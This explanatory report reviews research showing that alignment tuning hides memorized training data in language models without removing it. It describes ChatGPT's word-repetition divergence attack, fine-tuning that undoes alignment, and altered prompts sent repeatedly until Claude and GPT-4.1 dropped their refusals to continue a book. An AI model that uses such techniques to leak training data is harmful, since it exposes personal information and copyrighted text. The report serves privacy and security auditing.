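# Milad Nasr on why alignment tuning does not remove memorized training data

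## What do Nasr and his coauthors claim?

Milad Nasr is a researcher in machine-learning security. Since 2023, he and his coauthors have argued that training a language model to be a well-behaved assistant hides memorized text without removing it. Some of that text is private or copyrighted. If they are right, a developer who tests only the finished assistant will underestimate how much memorized text a determined user can extract.

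In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, released in November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than ten thousand passages of training text from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. They wrote in the accompanying blog post that "chat alignment hides memorization", and concluded in the paper that current alignment techniques "do not eliminate memorization".

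Ten people wrote the paper, so the position is the group's. According to their list of contributions, Nasr first discovered that a certain kind of input made ChatGPT behave strangely, and he and Nicholas Carlini confirmed that the output was memorized training data. Both men worked at Google DeepMind at the time. MATS's *Milad Nasr*, an undated mentor page from a research training programme, lists him as a research scientist at OpenAI, so he has apparently since joined the company that makes ChatGPT.

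### Base model, aligned model, deployed system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer program uses to predict text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the predictions fit billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues documents. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably follow "once upon a" with "time". A memorized passage is an extreme case, in which the most likely next token matches the training text at every step for a whole paragraph.

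Base models make poor assistants. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, say this is because the internet text they are trained on contains few instructions paired with answers and a good deal of bias and profanity. Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, they give it example tasks with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of output they prefer more likely. These two stages make up alignment tuning, which produces an aligned model that follows instructions, keeps to a chat persona and declines some requests. Tuning starts from the base model's weights and modifies them, so whatever the base model had memorized is there when tuning begins. The dispute is over what happens to it next.

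Most people reach a model through a deployed system, which puts the aligned model behind a user interface or an API, often with filters on its inputs and outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention one filter that checks each answer against a database of copyrighted works before the user receives it. Even a filter that works perfectly does not change the model's weights.

### Memorization and extraction

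The argument depends on the distinction between memorization and extraction. A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the 2023 paper, explains it in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Memorization means that a piece of training text is stored in some form in the model's weights. Extraction means that the model reproduces that text in its output. Extraction requires memorization, but a model may memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

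Not everyone accepts that the text is in the model at all. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, joked that a toothpick also contains today's newspaper if you measure it precisely enough and translate the measurements in the right way. On this view, the text comes entirely from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a model, unlike a toothpick, gets its contents from its training data and is better at producing some outputs than others. How much a given prompt contributes is still a fair question, and the formal definitions are useful here because they specify who writes the prompt and what that person knows.

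Nasr and colleagues write 𝕏 for the training set and Gen for the model's generation routine, so that Gen(p) is the model's output when the prompt is p. They then define two kinds of memorization:

- Extractable memorization: a training text x is extractably memorized if someone without access to 𝕏 can construct a prompt p for which Gen(p) = x.
- Discoverable memorization: where 𝕏 contains a passage that begins with p and continues with x, the continuation x is discoverably memorized if Gen(p) = x.

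The equation is the same in both, and only the origin of p differs.

An evaluator who holds the training data can give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and let it write 50 more. If the output matches the last 50 tokens of the passage exactly, the model has discoverably memorized them. A tester who has never seen the passage can instead give the model unrelated input, such as a few words from an encyclopedia, and let it write at length. Someone then searches the output for long runs of text that also occur in the training data. If the same last 50 tokens turn up, they are extractably memorized, even though the tester did not supply the first half of the passage.

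Nasr and colleagues compared the two tests on 16,647 training sequences from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model whose training data is public. Given the true beginning of a passage, the model produced the continuation in 5,010 cases. It produced 2,417 of the sequences when prompted with random snippets, over several hundred billion tokens of output, and 1,799 of these were among the 5,010. So an attacker without the training data could recover a little over a third of what the first test found, plus 618 sequences it missed. Researchers often treat discoverable memorization, which the first test measures, as an upper bound on what an attacker could recover, but the 618 extra sequences show that the bound is only rough. The group suspects that the first test missed them because it allowed the model only the most likely token at each step.

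The first of these tests can fail on an aligned model. The chat interface wraps p as a user's message and adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model replies to p instead of continuing it. Tuning may also have taught the model to decline. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, from a passage that they later showed it had memorized. It replied that they had not provided complete information. The definition requires Gen(p) to equal x, so the test finds no memorization here, which is what the group means by hiding.

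### The 50-token standard

Nasr and his colleagues count an extraction only when the output contains at least 50 consecutive tokens that appear verbatim in the training data. Cooper converts this to roughly 37 English words and describes it as the minimum that the field accepts.

Shorter matches may be coincidence. In one long output, ChatGPT wrote "I mean, it was dark, but", a ten-token sequence that also appears in a public training set. Nasr and his coauthors do not count this as evidence of memorization. The chance of a coincidental match falls quickly with length. If a fluent writer had an even chance of matching each token, for example, a five-token match would occur once in 32 tries, and a 50-token match about once in 10¹⁵.

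Real text is less regular than that, because stock phrases are much easier to guess than names or figures. So the group set the threshold by looking for overlaps involving news articles that postdate the largest public training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to get a threshold of 50. They also exclude strings with little variety, such as lists of numbers or repeated blank space, which can be long without being evidence of memorization.

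They concede that the 50-token threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the overall trends held at other thresholds. A model that did worse than another at 50 tokens also did worse at 40 and at 100. The rule tends to undercount because it excludes cases such as a 90-token passage reproduced with one wrong word in the middle, even though few readers would doubt where that passage came from.

Even a long match with the training data is not evidence of memorization if the prompt already contains the text. Cooper gives the example of a user who includes the first sentence of *Harry Potter* in a prompt and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot will do so whether or not the sentence is stored in its weights.

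### Four claims in one

The group's position combines four claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others.

1. Text that a model memorized in pretraining survives alignment tuning.
2. Alignment tuning lowers the rate at which ordinary tests find that text.
3. Some other input, or some further training, can bring the text out.
4. Tests of the aligned model alone therefore underestimate how much can leak.

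Models eventually forget memorized text as they train on new data, but this can take several passes over that data, and pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer than alignment tuning. Nasr and his coauthors think this explains why they saw so little forgetting. It is easier to confirm that memorized text survived tuning than to rule it out, because researchers mostly measure memorization by extraction. If they extract a long passage from an aligned model, it was evidently in the weights. A passage they fail to extract may be gone, or may only need a better prompt.

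The least contentious claim, at least for ChatGPT, is that tuning lowers the measured rate at which a model emits training text. ChatGPT emitted almost none under ordinary prompting in 2023, but that result alone would also be expected if tuning had erased the text.

The threat to privacy therefore depends largely on whether anyone can extract the memorized text, though its survival might matter for copyright even if nobody could. The extraction paper cites Carlini and colleagues for the general point that adversarial input, meaning input designed to make a model misbehave, can undo alignment. In their experiments, they got aligned models to produce toxic language by altering images in the input. They warned that the failure of existing text-based attacks did not prove that models were safe.

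In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), a revised version of the 2023 work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues report two methods that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. One method, added in the revision, is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small new dataset. Cooper points out that fine-tuning changes the model, so it is no longer the one most users reach. Text that appears only after fine-tuning is good evidence that memorization survived alignment, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary user could extract from the public chatbot.

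The claim about testing follows from the other three, but filters complicate it. Training data leaks to the public through the deployed system, where a filter may block text that the aligned model would emit. Testing the model without its filters can therefore overstate what reaches users, even though testing with ordinary prompts understates what the model can produce.

The hiding that the group describes is a large effect of alignment tuning. They call alignment a promising way to reduce vulnerabilities in the general case and object only to relying on it in the worst case. That emphasis on the worst case comes from their field. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) explains that he writes about memorization from a privacy and security angle. He gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and then releases it. Even one leaked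 record would be a serious failure, however rarely the model produced one.

They also don't claim that every aligned model leaks training data at the same rate. Their 2023 method for ChatGPT was specific to that model, and as far as they knew, it worked on no other commercial model they had tried. Rates also differ among open models without ChatGPT's alignment. When Nasr and colleagues gave nine of them the same kind of random prompts, the share of output in verbatim 50-token matches ranged from 0.16% for the smallest GPT-Neo model to 1.44% for the larger of two RedPajama models.

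## What did the 2023 tests of ChatGPT find?

The experiments tested only gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to developers in 2023. Nasr and colleagues came across the flaw on July 11 of that year, told OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since patched it, so the results are historical. They matter to the argument because the group showed, passage by passage, that an ordinary test missed text the model had memorized.

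### Checking outputs against the web

OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-3.5-turbo, so outsiders cannot look up whether an output came from it. As a substitute, the group merged four public collections of training text, mostly scraped from the web, into one of 9 terabytes. They searched it with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. A program can find a string by repeatedly halving the range of the index it searches, without reading the whole collection. The index took up 45 terabytes. Building it and running every search in the paper took three weeks on one large machine.

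If an output matches 50 tokens of this collection, the text was on the web and the model was very probably trained on a copy of it. An output without a match may also be memorized, because OpenAI may have trained on pages that the collection lacks, so the method gives a lower bound on the amount of memorized text in the outputs.

To estimate how much memorization the index missed, the group checked 494 outputs by hand, searching Google for each 50-token piece. They judged 150 of the outputs to be memorized, while the index had found only 70. Some of that gap may exist because the human searchers also accepted nearly verbatim matches, but the automatic count probably still misses a good deal.

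Matching a model's output to existing text can also overcount memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a match is good evidence of memorization only if the model produces training text more readily than comparable text outside its training data. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. It reproduced 10-token endings of passages outside its training data about 24% as often as endings of passages in the training data.

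Fifty tokens is a far stricter requirement than ten, but the 2023 paper has no matched comparison of this kind for ChatGPT. A capable model might write some of the text counted as extracted, such as an alphabetical list of countries, without having memorized any particular page. Other finds are much harder to explain without memorization, such as a bitcoin address that ChatGPT produced exactly, which no model could guess.

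### What ordinary prompts found

The chat format prevents direct continuation, and tuning may have taught the model to evade such requests, so the group had to adapt the random-snippet test. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo to write out a few random tokens and then continue. In one example it copied the tokens, said hello and offered to help. Several thousand such prompts yielded 50 million tokens of output, of which 0.02% lay in passages copied from the web collection. That is about 10,000 tokens, or at most 200 passages of the minimum length.

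For comparison, a small version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters emitted copied text at a rate of 0.031%. The rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations, was 0.852%, roughly 40 times that of the chat model.

This is the main evidence for the claim that alignment tuning lowers the rate at which ordinary tests find memorized text. But the two OpenAI models differ in format as well as training, which weakens the evidence. In their 2025 revision, Nasr and colleagues write that alignment and chat templates "may be responsible for the difference". Sending the chat model raw text without the chat template would help separate the effects of training and format, but OpenAI's interface did not allow that.

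### What divergence released

The group found that when ChatGPT was asked to repeat a word over and over, it would do so, often several hundred times, and then diverge into unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction of the outputs contained passages copied from the training data.

They do not know for certain why this happens. They guess that a long repetition affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in pretraining, after which a base model ignores what came before and starts over. They found some support for this in LLaMA 7B, an open model, where the internal representation of a repeated word became similar to that of the corresponding marker. But LLaMA 7B emitted no training data when it diverged, so such a reset cannot be the whole explanation.

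With these prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo emitted training text about 150 times as often as before, or in around 3% of its output. The figure depends heavily on the prompts, since some words released over a hundred times as much training text as others. The experiment measured the share of output that was training text, and a model could reach 3% by that measure after memorizing far less than 3% of its training data. Cooper (2024) misreads the finding in the doctoral dissertation *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, describing it as ChatGPT having memorized nearly 3% of its training data.

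Nasr and colleagues recovered over 10,000 unique passages for $200 in fees to OpenAI. The 2025 revision gives the count as 27,171 for the same sum. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long, and several hundred exceeded 1,000. The passages included paragraphs from novels, all of Poe's "The Raven" and the abstract of a paper in *Nature*.

The memorized text also included personal information. The group used pattern-matching and a language model to flag anything in 15,000 outputs that looked like a phone number, address, name or birthday, then looked up the flagged strings in their web collection. By this count, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorized personal information. The 2025 revision counts only phone numbers and email addresses, and reports one or the other in 9.5% of 15,309 divergent outputs. Neither percentage describes ordinary ChatGPT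 conversations.

The divergence results show that some other input can make this one model output memorized text. They are also strong evidence that the text survived alignment tuning, because the model had already been tuned when it produced the text. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model might have memorized the passages during tuning.

One estimate of how much more text there was to extract extrapolates from the passages the group recovered. It uses a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which is based on how often items repeat. If a sample contains *n* draws and *n*₁ of the items in it have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next draw will be new is roughly *n*₁/*n*. ChatGPT had emitted over 93% of the memorized strings only once, which suggests a large pool of memorized text. Extrapolating with this method gives at least 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences.

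The group says this estimate is likely to be exceptionally poor. When they tried the method on GPT-Neo 6B, the estimate stabilized only after 500 million extracted examples and was too low with fewer. They had over a thousand times fewer from ChatGPT, so they also compared the two models. If new passages kept appearing in ChatGPT's output as they had in GPT-Neo's, the total would be hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. That assumes two very different models behave alike over a range that nobody has tested for ChatGPT. The gigabyte figure is an informed guess, and the case for hidden memorization doesn't depend on it.

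### The same passages under an ordinary test

After the divergence experiment, the group had a list of passages they knew gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized, because it had written them out. They could then check how many of these an ordinary test would have caught.

The researchers tested for discoverable memorization on the 1,000 longest passages, prompting the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each. This setup strongly favors the tester, who starts with the true beginning of a passage that the model is known to have memorized.

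The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly and got no more than about five tokens wrong in a further 4%. The group then gave the same beginnings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which completed 75% exactly and came within five words of the true ending in 84% of cases.

The chat model completed about 35 of the 1,000 passages, and the instruct model about 750. An auditor who had the training data but tested only the chat model on these passages would find about 35 memorized and miss the other 965, even though the same model had already emitted all of them in response to a different prompt. Counting near misses as successes would reduce the number of missed passages only to about 925.

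This is the paper's strongest evidence that testing only the aligned model underestimates how much training data can leak. It doesn't depend on the instruct model or on any theory of why the test failed.

The instruct model could complete three quarters of the passages that the chat model had leaked, even though OpenAI probably tuned the two models on different data. Nasr and colleagues infer that both models learned these passages in pretraining. This largely addresses the concern that the chat model learned them during tuning, in which case they would not be evidence that memorized data survives tuning.

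The group chose the longest passages from those that had already leaked, so the 3.5% doesn't measure the share of its training data that ChatGPT memorized, or the share of all its memorized text that an ordinary test would detect. The passages also aren't fully independent, since four of the 100 longest contain the same text about the silent-film actor Harry Carey.

The selection of passages does not explain the gap between the two models, however. The chat model had produced the passages, so any selection bias in the second test should have favored the chat model.

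A more serious limitation is that neither model is a base model. The 2023 paper describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as "still aligned", though much closer to a base model because it is not conversational. The 2025 revision calls it "not aligned". The earlier description seems safer, since the model had been through instruction tuning, which this report counts as part of alignment tuning. The test therefore compared a chat model with a related model that had been less heavily tuned. The true base model would presumably have completed more than 75%, but OpenAI never released it, so the group could not check.

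For the same reason, the comparison cannot isolate the cause. The chat model may have failed because tuning had changed what it tends to write, because the chat format stopped it from continuing the text directly, or both. Nasr and colleagues say only that discoverable memorization in ChatGPT is low "likely because of alignment". The distinction matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what alignment tuning does to a model, but hardly matters to someone auditing the chat model, since the test misses the passages either way.

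The 75% may also include text the model predicted without having memorized it. Long passages from the web contain a lot of legal and commercial boilerplate, and a capable model given most of a standard disclaimer might write the rest correctly. Testing the model on a matched set of documents it had never seen, of the kind Cooper and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the 75% comes from predictability. I expect the share to be modest, given the 50-token requirement, but the paper did not include this test.

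### Why the text survived tuning

Earlier work by some of the same researchers both supports and complicates the group's explanation that alignment tuning is too short to cause much forgetting. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that standard image, speech and language models forget training examples over time, although in the worst case a model can retain one forever. They suggested that examples seen early in a long training process, such as pretraining examples, may become less vulnerable to privacy attacks as training continues. Tuning should therefore erase some pretraining text, but how much should depend on how long it lasts, which OpenAI has not disclosed for gpt-3.5-turbo. Nasr and his coauthors did not run an experiment that varied the length of tuning, so their explanation is a plausible hypothesis.

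The 1,000 passages also cannot be used to measure how much the model forgot. The chat model leaked all of them, so they had all survived tuning, and the sample could not include any passage that tuning had erased. A better measure would start with passages extracted from the base model and check how many the chat model could still produce under any prompt. The group could not do this because it did not have the base model.

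They report one indirect sign that the losses were small. As they extracted more text from the chat model and the instruct model, they kept finding new passages at a similar rate in both, and faster than in any other model they studied. This suggests that the two models retain similarly large amounts of memorized text, though the group had to use different prompts to extract it.

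## Do later studies of other models bear the claim out?

The word-repetition method worked on gpt-3.5-turbo, and Nasr and colleagues knew of no other commercial model it worked on. One model is too little evidence for a claim about alignment tuning in general. Several teams have since used other methods to recover memorized text from other aligned models, so the claim that such text can survive alignment tuning now seems well supported. It is less clear whether tuning erases some of the text, because few researchers have measured the same passages before and after it.

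### Undoing alignment by fine-tuning

Javier Rando used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to run the fine-tuning experiments that Nasr and colleagues added in their 2025 revision. He and Florian Tramèr described them in a 2024 blog post. According to SPY Lab, their group at ETH Zurich, fine-tuning extracted five times as many training documents as the divergence attack and could also reconstruct specific documents. One of their plots, which Cooper reproduces, shows pieces of *New York Times* articles they extracted from ChatGPT this way.

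These results come from a model altered by further fine-tuning, so they are better evidence of what survived alignment tuning than of what the public can extract. If the model writes out a long stretch of a newspaper article word for word, and neither the prompt nor the new fine-tuning dataset contains that text, the model must have learned it before the further fine-tuning.

Ko, Billa and colleagues tested the idea on open models, whose internal probabilities they could inspect. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), they first gave Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, 500 prompts of the word-repetition kind. It stopped repeating in 78% of cases but rarely produced memorized text. When it did, a run of unusually uncertain predictions came first. They measured the uncertainty as entropy:

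H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

Here p(u) is the probability the model gives to token u, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. H is close to 0 when nearly all the probability is on one token, and 10 bits when it is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens.

Ko and colleagues then searched for inputs that keep the entropy high. For aligned models, they added a fine-tuning step meant to weaken the alignment. Their highest extraction rates were 18.8% for Llama 3 Instruct 70B and 10.6% for Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B. The earlier fine-tuning attack reached 2.8% and 1.0% on the same models when the attacker had no access to training data.

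These percentages are not comparable with the 3% from ChatGPT. Ko and his colleagues judged whole responses, whereas the 2023 figure was a share of all the text produced. They also accept passages with a few mismatched tokens, so a strict verbatim count could be lower. Their method needs the model's weights and bypasses the chat template, so it is a worst-case test of an open model. Still, it extracted several times more from the same two models than the earlier attack had, so a low rate under one attack is weak evidence that a model has memorized little.

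### Books from unmodified chatbots

Evidence about deployed systems comes from Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models without changing any weights. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long near-verbatim blocks. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

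| Model | Safeguards bypassed? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the original request. The team had to send altered versions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 until each complied, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

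Claude fits the group's account best. It refused to continue the book when asked directly, but wrote out nearly all of it once the team got past the refusal. Gemini and Grok fit less well, because whatever alignment tuning they had did not stop them from reproducing text from this book when asked directly. Their results are good evidence that memorized text survives tuning, but not that tuning reliably conceals it.

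The GPT-4.1 result is the hardest to interpret. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4.0% measures only how far the team got before the refusal. It doesn't establish whether the rest of the book is in the weights.

*Harry Potter* is also an unusually favorable case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorized, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, two from this group and two in the public domain. The table does not rank the models, because the team used different settings for each and did not claim to have found the most that any could leak.

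### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, using one author's books as the examples. They then gave the models summaries of books outside the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, and that fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led them to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

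Cooper, a co-author of both the ChatGPT work and the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that the 85–90% figure is invalid, partly because it counts very short matches. The team generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, about 100 times the length of the book in total, and counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any match of five or more words. Five-word phrases often recur by coincidence, and generating so much text made such matches more likely. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output had copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to expand.

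The prompts are another problem. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt and kept the events in order, so it gave the model names, actions and some distinctive words. A capable model could combine these into a phrase from the book without having memorized it. Liu and colleagues removed any run of five words that also appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't exclude phrases whose words appeared separately in the prompt.

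Cooper's third complaint is that Liu and colleagues never ran the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. The models could not have memorized those books, so any coverage would have been a false positive. As a comparison, the team fine-tuned the models on synthetic stories, and GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. But that comparison changes the fine-tuning data, not whether the model had seen the book being tested.

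A version of the paper that appears to postdate the critique partly answers it by breaking the coverage down by length of match. After fine-tuning on Murakami, average coverage of other authors' books was 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. On average, then, roughly 3% of a book (5.6% of 48.5%) was in passages that would clearly meet the field's standard, compared with about half when shorter matches are included.

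The same version adds a check for coincidental matches. Outputs written from one book's summaries covered 11.1% of an unrelated book on average, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 48.5%. But the check can't measure how much of the match comes from wording leaked by the summaries, because it compares outputs with a book other than the one summarized.

Liu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the length of the passage the model reproduced. This is some evidence against leakage, though a correlation would not detect help that all the summaries gave equally. Cooper asked for a test on unseen books, which neither analysis provides.

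None of this undermines the long passages, which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction. The longest in a single output is more than 460 words, from a book outside the fine-tuning data, and a model could not produce that by chance from a summary. In GPT-4o's outputs, matches of 50 words or more cover 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Before fine-tuning, the same model, given the same kind of prompt, copied no passage longer than 26 words from any of the 81 books.

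The study supports Nasr and his coauthors on the long passages. GPT-4o had memorized them and did not reproduce them in response to an ordinary request, but it did after it was fine-tuned on other text.

### What later training erases

Like the 2023 tests, these studies start from text that somebody recovered, so they can't show what tuning destroyed. Two studies of code models start instead from passages that a model could produce before further training.

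Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, an open model with public training data. They took 1,000 passages of Java code that each occurred more than three times in that data and checked whether the model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each from the preceding text. The largest version, with 15 billion parameters, did so for 54.9% of the passages. After they fine-tuned it with three passes through 20,000 new Java files, the figure fell to 23.5%. The model was most likely to stop reproducing software licence text.

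That is a large loss from a modest amount of training. Refusals or a chat persona can't explain it, because StarCoder2 was completing code both before and after. But Salerno and colleagues trained the model to predict more code, which is much the same task as pretraining and is not alignment tuning. Their result doesn't show that training on human preferences would have an effect of the same size.

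The result also differs from Rando's, probably because the two models had been trained differently beforehand. Fine-tuning made StarCoder2 output less memorized text and ChatGPT output more. StarCoder2 was a base model that already continued documents, so new training could mostly only disrupt the text it had memorized. ChatGPT had been trained to avoid continuing documents, and fine-tuning weakened that habit. Fine-tuning may also have erased some of ChatGPT's memorized text, but weakening the habit evidently had a larger effect.

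Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, studied something closer to alignment tuning. They fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemini Nano-1, on synthetic Python programs and identified 319 that it had memorized. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted a program only if a control model that had never seen it failed to complete it. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model, the second stage of alignment tuning. Afterwards the model could complete only 43–47% of the 319.

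This kind of training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of the model it started from. The strength of the penalty made little difference for the 319 programs, but it mattered much more in a test with made-up file paths resembling personal information. The model reproduced these paths in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning. Afterward, the rate was still 54.8% with the strongest penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a weaker one and 12.6% with the weakest. Pappu and colleagues write in their abstract that most memorized examples survive, which is true of the file paths under the two stronger penalties but not of the 319 programs.

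Their examples came from the fine-tuning stage, shortly before reinforcement learning, so the survival rate for pretraining text could be very different. The test also prompted the model only with the original beginning of each program. If the model no longer writes a program, reinforcement learning may only have made a different continuation more likely, and the program may still be recoverable in some other way. The fall from 319 to about 145 is therefore an upper limit on what reinforcement learning erased.

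Alignment tuning can add memorized text too. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), Barbero, Gu and colleagues gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening of its chat template, and it produced questions and answers that closely resembled examples from its alignment data. Comparing the texts by meaning, using a second model to score their similarity, found at least ten times as many matches as comparing them by characters, which found almost none. In one case OLMo 2 reproduced a multiple-choice maths problem with the same numbers and correct answer but different wrong options.

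Such a resemblance is weaker evidence of memorization than 50 verbatim tokens, since a model trained on thousands of similar exercises might well write another like them. The finding also doesn't extend directly to closed models, whose users can't control the template. The template hindered Nasr and his coauthors when they wanted ChatGPT to continue web pages, while Barbero and colleagues used it to extract alignment data. The training data a model outputs seems to depend heavily on which stage of its training the input resembles.

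### Hidden and partly erased

A model stores text as probabilities, and later training can lower those probabilities without erasing the text. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage a probability of 99%. It will write the whole passage in about 60% of attempts, because 0.99⁵⁰ is roughly 0.6. If later training lowers the probability to 90%, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. A tester who tried a few times would conclude that the passage was gone, although the model would still be far more likely to write it than one that had never seen it.

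Alignment tuning can both hide a memorized passage and partly erase it. It may slightly weaken the model's memory of the passage and also teach the model to answer in a style in which the passage would never appear. Fine-tuning or bypassing a refusal can undo the change of style, and the model then reproduces the passage if its memory of it is still strong enough.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the two effects, using Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released both the base and aligned models. By their coverage measure, the base model reproduced as much as 92% of a book, including a passage of 2,680 words. The aligned model scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book. After fine-tuning on Murakami, it scored between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

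This measure counts five-word matches, so fine-tuning on novels may raise the score simply by making the model write more like a novelist. If the measure were sound, most of the drop would come from memorized text being hidden rather than erased, and erasure could explain at most the part that fine-tuning failed to restore. The direction of the result is believable because it agrees with the long passages recovered from other models, but the proportions are not yet known. Counting only matches of at least 50 tokens at all three stages would give a much better estimate.

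## What should be tested before and after a model is deployed?

Nasr and his coauthors advise developers to test the base model, the aligned model and the deployed system, because testing only one can miss problems that testing another would reveal. They also want ordinary users and independent organizations to run tests.

Heavy use of a model does not replace such testing. By late 2023, a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, and as far as Nasr's group could tell, none had noticed how readily it could emit training data. Nasr and colleagues note that several researchers independently found the word-repetition flaw that August but did not realize that the strange text was training data. Nasr's own group took about three weeks to realize it, and only after finding the text in a public dataset. An outside tester therefore needs data to compare outputs with, as well as access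 to the model.

### The case for testing the base model

The group recommends routinely measuring discoverable memorization by giving the model the actual beginnings of training passages. This is much easier than searching for an attack, and it works even if nobody has found one.

The test requires passages from the training data and a model that continues text. In *How much more extraction risk do we find* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues describe the standard version as a test for open-weight base models, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders usually have neither the training data nor the base model behind a commercial chatbot. Even a perfect copy of ChatGPT's training data would have helped them little, because the chat model rarely completed even the passages it had already leaked, though the instruct model usually did. The group thinks the base model might have been easy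 to audit, but OpenAI had not released it.

The group itself raises the strongest objection to this advice, which is that text memorized by the base model should not count against the aligned model. A base model trained on the internet can also write hate speech, and nobody would be surprised to learn that ChatGPT's base model could. Alignment tuning exists to prevent such output.

The objection is right that a leak from the base model does not prove that users can get the same text from the chatbot, which is why the group also recommends testing the deployed system. But the comparison with hate speech only partly holds. Testing a base model for hate speech would tell a developer little, because nearly any base model can compose it. Memorization varies between models and between passages, and no prompt can recover a patient's record from a model that never memorized it. If the base model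 does leak, testers can also check the finished product for the same passages. The objection doesn't apply to open-weight base models, because the public gets the base model itself.

### Four possible results

Suppose a developer tries 10,000 training passages on the base model, and testers then attack the deployed system with prompts of their own.

If both tests find leakage, memorized text is getting past the alignment tuning and the filters, and the developer should not release the system in that state. The base-model result also gives some idea of how much text could leak. If the testers extracted five passages from the system but the base model completed 100, more passages could probably be extracted from the system.

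If the base model leaks training text and the deployed system does not, the tester can conclude that the base model memorized the text and that these prompts failed to extract it from the deployed system. Tuning may have erased or hidden the text, or a filter may have blocked it, but the tester cannot determine which from these two tests. ChatGPT fit this pattern in 2023, with the instruct model used in place of the base model, until a different prompt extracted the text. The sensible next step is to attack the system again, targeting the 100 passages that the base model completed.

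A deployed system sometimes leaks text even though its base model passed the test. The sample of 10,000 may have left out the passage in question, or the model may have memorized it during alignment tuning. The model may also never have memorized it. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), points out that personal information in an answer may come from a web search or a document the user uploaded. A tester should turn off web search, remove any uploaded documents, and try again before concluding that the text is in the weights.

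Even the best result, in which neither test finds anything, covers only the passages and prompts that the testers tried. If a model completes none of *n* randomly chosen training passages, the tester can be 95% confident that it would complete less than about 3/*n* of the whole training set, because (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. For 10,000 passages, that limit is 0.03%. Google's Gemma 2 27B model was trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). That is 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, and 0.03% of them is 39 million. The tester can't calculate a comparable limit for the deployed system, because the test prompts are not a random sample of what an attacker might try.

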